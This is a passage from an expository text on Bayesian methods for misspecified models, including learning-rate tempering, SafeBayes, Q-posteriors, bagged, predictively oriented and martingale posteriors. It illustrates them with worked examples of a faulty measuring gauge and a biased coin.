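$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid y)\big) - \log p(y)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only if q is the posterior.

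For the coin, moving from equal weights to certainty in the 60% model lowers the first penalty, for fitting the tosses poorly, by 2.43 and raises the second, for moving away from the prior, by 0.69. On this reading, the posterior weight of 99.2% on the 60% model is the best compromise between the two penalties, and this doesn't require believing that either model is true.

Jewson gives a reason for each of these two penalties. With the KL divergence, updating on half the data and then on the other half gives the same answer as updating on everything at once. The negative log-probability is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability a model gave to what happened. Someone who accepts both penalties can therefore keep using Bayes' rule with a wrong model. But neither penalty concerns coverage, so the intervals can still be badly wrong.

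The modeller can also replace the negative log-probability with another loss ℓ(y, θ). The solution is then proportional to p(θ) exp(−ℓ(y, θ)), which statisticians call a Gibbs posterior. The loss determines which parameter value the posterior settles on. In an earlier example, typing errors added 100 mm to 1% of an operator's readings, and the posterior settled on a length 1 mm too long. If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, the posterior settles on the median reading, which is only about 0.01 mm too long.

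However, a loss has no natural scale. Probabilities have a fixed scale because they must add up to 1, but the operator could state the absolute errors in millimetres or in tenths of a millimetre, and the second choice multiplies the loss by ten. In large samples, this doesn't change the estimate but divides the posterior variance by ten, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the loss.

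### The learning rate

The same question arises with the ordinary likelihood. A learning rate η is an exponent that sets the weight of the data against the prior:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^\eta$$

Bayes' rule has η = 1, and η = 0 returns the prior. For n readings of a rod with assumed noise variance σ² and prior variance τ², the posterior is still normal, with

$$\frac{1}{\text{posterior variance}} = \frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{\eta n}{\sigma^2}$$

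With a learning rate of η, n readings count as ηn readings, which has the same effect as assuming a noise variance of σ²/η. The learning rate can therefore correct the posterior from the faulty gauge, whose noise variance is 4 when the operator assumes 1. With η = 1/4, one reading of 102 mm gives the length a posterior mean of 100.4 mm and a variance of 0.8, the same as if the operator had known about the fault.

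His prediction of the next reading is still wrong, because the learning rate changes only the epistemic part of the predictive variance. He still adds a noise variance of 1 instead of 4.

A learning rate doesn't help much far from the data either. For the straight line fitted to y = x² at inputs 1 and 2, a rate of 0.4 changes the prediction at x = 10, where the true value is 100, from 15.0 to 12.0 and its standard deviation from 4.2 to 5.9. With more data, ηn keeps growing, and the posterior contracts around the same wrong slope as before.

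Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a way to stop the contraction. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the observed data being close to data generated by the model, rather than on the model having generated the observed data exactly. In one common version, this is approximately equivalent to using a learning rate of α/(α + n) for n observations, so the data count as fewer than α observations however large n is. A modeller who expects a larger error in the model chooses a smaller α.

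### Choosing the rate by prediction

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a small enough rate can cure the overfitting they found with points at the origin. Let g be the true distribution and θ* the pseudo-true parameter. The rate is small enough if, for every θ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y \mid \theta^*)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1$$

We can then multiply g by the ratio inside the brackets and treat the product as a new model. At θ = θ* the product equals g, so the new model is correctly specified. Its ordinary posterior equals the old model's posterior with learning rate η, so the usual convergence results apply.

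For the faulty gauge, if θ differs from the rod's length by d, the expectation is exp(ηd²(4η − 1)/2). This is at most 1 exactly when η is at most 1/4, the rate that gave the right posterior. A lower rate slows learning, because the error bound is roughly proportional to 1/(ηn). A rate of 0.4 needs about 2.5 times as much data as a rate of 1 to reach the same bound.

Nobody can calculate the threshold without knowing g. SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, looks for a good rate in the data:

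1. Choose a list of rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order and compute the posterior from the outcomes so far.
3. For each parameter value, take the negative log-probability it gives to the next outcome, and average this over the posterior.
4. Add up these losses and pick the rate with the smallest total.

The marginal likelihood differs only in step 3, where it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. A posterior can therefore score well if its average predicts well, even if its members predict badly, which is how the overfitted polynomials scored best. As a result, choosing η by empirical Bayes gives a rate that is too high, and Grünwald and van Ommen report that putting a prior on η works no better. SafeBayes gives a low loss only if most of the posterior's members predict well individually.

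With the polynomials and 100 points, SafeBayes selected a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did when the noise was constant. That is as good as anyone could expect, since half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

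The procedure needs a posterior for each rate at each position in the data, so 25 rates and 100 observations require 2,500 posteriors. This is easy in linear regression, where the posterior has a formula, but slow if each posterior needs a Markov chain. SafeBayes is designed to find the best single distribution in the model, while other methods that Jewson reviews set the rate to give correct coverage over repeated data sets or to match the spread of a bootstrap. The methods can therefore give different rates for the same data.

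### Correcting each direction separately

Even the best rate can't correct the intervals for all parameters at once. When the operator measured two rods together and ignored the correlation between their errors, his interval for the average length was too narrow and his interval for the difference was too wide. A rate of 0.56 corrects the interval for the average but makes the one for the difference three times too wide. A rate of 5 corrects the interval for the difference but reduces the coverage of the one for the average to 49%.

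The sandwich covariance H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n gives the correct spread in every direction, where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood and V is the variance of the scores. In 2013, Ulrich Müller proposed replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has this covariance and is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. He proved that, in large samples, decisions about the pseudo-true parameter generally have a lower average loss when they are based on this distribution instead of the original posterior.

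Frazier and colleagues build the correction into the posterior itself. Let m(θ) be the sum of the scores at θ, and W(θ) an estimate of the variance of a single score. Their Q-posterior is

$$p_Q(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,|W(\theta)|^{-1/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2n}\,m(\theta)^\top W(\theta)^{-1} m(\theta)\right)$$

At the pseudo-true parameter the scores average zero, apart from chance. A parameter value loses probability if its average score is further from zero than chance would explain, and W measures how much chance can explain. Near the estimate θ̂, the sum m(θ) is approximately nH(θ̂ − θ). The exponent is then

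$$-\frac n2\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H V^{-1} H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

which is the exponent of a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. With the faulty gauge, W is the variance of the actual readings, about 4, so the posterior variance of the length is 4/n, as it should be.

The Q-posterior needs only the score of each observation, not a learning rate or second derivatives. It also stays within limits on a parameter, such as a variance that must be positive, which a normal approximation can violate. In large samples, it should perform as well as the standard posterior when the model is right. In small samples, the estimate of W is uncertain. With 50 parameters, W has 1,275 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 observations.

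In the simulated regressions described earlier, Frazier and colleagues report coverage close to 95% for the Q-posterior, both with and without noise that depended on an input. Its coverage was about 97% in the comparison case, where the model was supposed to be correct. But even in that case, the standard posterior's intervals fell well short of 95% coverage, and the Q-posterior's variance was nearly four times as large as the standard posterior's. The two variances should have been similar under a correct model, so the experiment doesn't show how much precision the method loses when the model is right.

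### Bagged posteriors

Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller start from reproducibility, the idea that two laboratories studying the same thing with the same model shouldn't reach contradictory conclusions. If each has a valid 95% interval, both intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time, so they must overlap at least that often. But two operators who each took many readings with the faulty gauge would get 95% credible intervals that overlap only 83% of the time.

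Their remedy is to resample the data with replacement many times, compute the posterior for each resample, and average the posteriors. (Variational bagging, described earlier, does the same with approximate posteriors.) The average has two sources of spread, the width of each posterior and the movement of its centre between resamples. In large samples, its covariance is

$$\frac{H^{-1}}{n} + \frac{H^{-1} V H^{-1}}{n}$$

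The second term is the correct covariance, so the total is always too large. We can compare the coverage of the resulting 95% intervals for the gauge, with many readings:

| True noise variance (assumed to be 1) | Standard posterior | Sandwich covariance | Bagged posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 95% | 97.2% |
| 25 | 30% | 95% | 95.4% |

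When the model is right, the bagged variance is twice what it should be. Drawing 2n observations in each resample would halve it, but coverage with a noise variance of 4 would then fall to 88%. The method needs no derivatives and works with any program that computes a posterior, but that program must run once for every resample, perhaps 50 or 100 times.

Bagging also stabilises the probabilities of whole models. For the coin, heads lead tails by 12 in the data, but the lead varies between resamples with a standard deviation of about 32. Most resamples give nearly all the probability to one model or the other, and the 60% model gets the higher probability in about 65% of resamples. This matches the probability that the 60% model is closer to the truth, so in this example the bagged probability fits Vassend's reading.

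### Scoring the averaged prediction

The Q-posterior and the bagged posterior improve the intervals for the pseudo-true parameter, but they still contract around it. The operator with the faulty gauge would know how uncertain the rod's length is and would still predict the next reading with a variance of about 1. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the objective so that it rewards good predictions directly. With the log score, their posterior is the distribution q that minimises

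$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log \int p(y_i \mid \theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)$$

Bayes' rule scores each parameter value separately because the logarithm is inside the integral. McLatchie and colleagues put the logarithm outside, as in stacking, so that only the averaged prediction is scored. SafeBayes is designed to keep the logarithm inside, because an average can predict well even when individual parameter values predict badly. McLatchie and colleagues want the best averaged prediction, even if the individual parameter values predict badly.

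For the faulty gauge, if the lengths under q have a variance of 3, adding the assumed noise variance of 1 gives the correct predictive variance of 4. More readings do not narrow q, even though 10,000 of them determine the rod's length to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, so q no longer describes what the operator knows about the rod. McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight on a parameter value as the share of the data that this value describes best.

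The coin shows how far apart the rules can be on the same 1,000 tosses:

| Rule | Weight on the 60% model | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| Learning rate of 0.4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Bagged posterior | 65% | 52.9% |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 53% | 50.6% |

McLatchie and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the models predicts better than any single one, their method eventually predicts better than Bayes' rule and Gibbs posteriors. In one of their examples, an input raises the outcome in a random half of the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. Describing this takes a mixture of two coefficients, and their posterior recovers both. They also fitted a simple curve for the chance of success to 5,988 golf putts from different distances. The ordinary posterior concentrated around one curve, while theirs stayed spread out.

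They argue that scientists think this way about a model they know to be imperfect. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that disagrees with direct measurements. More measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in the model's parameters.

The predictions are calibrated in the long run only if some mixture of the models reproduces the truth. No mixture of straight lines through the origin reproduces y = x². If we restrict the slopes to a normal distribution, then with unlimited data at inputs 1 and 2 the best such distribution has a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.33. At input 1, the mean squared error is 1.57, which is larger than the predictive variance of 1.11. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, the prediction is 17.6 with a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 1.0 from Bayes' rule. The objective scores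 predictions only where there are data, so the spread it produces elsewhere needn't match the error there.

The method also gives up sequential updating, the property that justified the KL divergence in Bayes' rule, so the user has to solve the whole problem again whenever a new observation arrives. The solution has no simple formula, so ordinary Markov chain samplers don't apply directly. When the model is right, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter, and the theory limits the loss in predictive accuracy to roughly 1/√n. But in that theory the total weight of the data grows only like √n. With 10,000 observations, the data count for about as much as 100 would under Bayes' rule, so the prior matters for much longer.

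White and colleagues got their improved results for the groundwater models with this kind of objective. It takes a lot of computation with physical models, because they had to estimate the predictive density itself from a limited number of model runs, while Bayes' rule needs only an average of log-likelihoods. They also studied a shortcut that estimates the density separately for each measurement. They describe the work as preliminary.

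### Using the difference as a test

If the model is right, the ordinary and the predictively oriented posteriors both concentrate on the true parameter. A clear difference between them in a large sample is therefore evidence that the model is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test. The test measures the difference between the two posteriors' predictions, then repeats the comparison on many data sets simulated from the fitted model. It rejects the model if the difference on the real data is larger than nearly all the simulated ones. For regressions that are linear in the parameters, the paper gives conditions under which the false alarm rate is correct in large samples.

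The test needs both posteriors for every simulated data set. To compute them, Liu and colleagues move a set of parameter values step by step towards the solution. For Bayes' rule, each observation pulls a parameter value in the direction that would make the observation more probable. For the predictively oriented posterior, they multiply each pull by

$$\frac{p(y_i \mid \theta)}{\int p(y_i \mid \theta')\,q(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

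This is how well the value θ explains the observation compared with the whole mixture. The observations that a value already explains well therefore affect it most, and different values come to fit different parts of the data. The change takes one line of code.

Liu and colleagues' main application is seismic tomography, which reconstructs the speed of waves underground from the times at which they reach sensors. The usual checks are impractical there because computing each likelihood requires solving a differential equation, and nearby measurements depend on one another so strongly that it is hard to hold any out. The full test also required too much computation, so they compared the two posteriors by eye and could tell a correct model from one with the wrong sensor locations.

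The comparison can detect a fault only if a mixture would reduce it. If the gauge's real noise variance is 0.25 but the operator assumes 1, the predictive variance is four times too large, and mixing over different lengths would increase it further. Both posteriors therefore concentrate on the same length, and the comparison doesn't detect the fault.

### Simulating the data nobody has seen

Martingale posteriors, which Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker introduced, dispense with the prior and the likelihood. They rest on the idea that we are uncertain about a quantity only because we haven't seen the whole population. The user supplies a rule that predicts the next observation from all the earlier ones, and then:

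1. simulates the next observation from the rule;
2. adds it to the data and updates the rule;
3. repeats this until the simulated data far outnumber the real ones;
4. calculates the quantity of interest, such as the mean, from the completed data set.

Running the simulation many times from the same real data gives a distribution for the quantity. Ordinary Bayes is a special case of this method. In the earlier example, a coin landed heads three times in four tosses, and a flat prior gave the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If we keep simulating tosses and updating this chance after each one, the long-run share of heads differs from run to run. Its distribution across runs is exactly the Bayesian posterior, with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18.

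This approach is attractive because the rule can be any good predictor. Nagler and Rügamer, for example, used a network trained to output predictions. The approach doesn't require a Markov chain, though the simulations can be long. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) find in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* that guarantees about the result hold if the completed data set is much larger than n^(3/2), where n is the number of real observations. When n is 10,000, this means well over a million observations.

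A prediction rule that replaces the prior and the likelihood still makes assumptions about the data. Suppose the operator predicts each new reading with a normal distribution centred on the average so far, with a variance of 1. The simulated average then drifts away from the observed average with a variance of about 1/n. If the real noise variance is 4, the observed average varies between data sets with a variance of 4/n, so his 95% interval again has 67% coverage.

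Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, prove that this is a general problem. The rule alone determines the width of the distribution, but the real data determine how much its centre varies. Depending on the rule, coverage can be 100% or arbitrarily close to zero. They propose checking the rule's predictions against the observed data before trusting the intervals.

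The posterior can also be centred in the wrong place. Frazier and Wang study a rule that predicts each new value slightly too high, by an amount that shrinks as the data grow. If the t-th prediction is too high by 1/√t, the simulated average ends up too high by about 2/√n, where n is the number of observations. With a noise variance of 1, that is two posterior standard deviations, so the 95% interval would contain the true mean less than half the time. If the bias never shrinks, the simulated average rises without limit and there is no posterior.

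In a regression example by Wang and colleagues, a 95% set from a misspecified rule had 78.5% coverage. They correct for this by starting each simulation from a different resample of the real data, and they prove that the resulting sets are conservative in large samples. The resampling takes no extra computation because a user has to run many simulations anyway, whereas bagging an ordinary posterior means recomputing it for every resample. In the gauge example, the variance becomes 1/n from the simulation plus 4/n from the resampling, which gives 97% coverage. As with the bagged posterior, the variance is twice as large as necessary when the rule is right.

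Resampling corrects the width of the intervals but not their centre. If the rule converges to the wrong value as the real data grow, it converges to the same value on the resamples, so with enough data the bagged intervals will also miss the truth.
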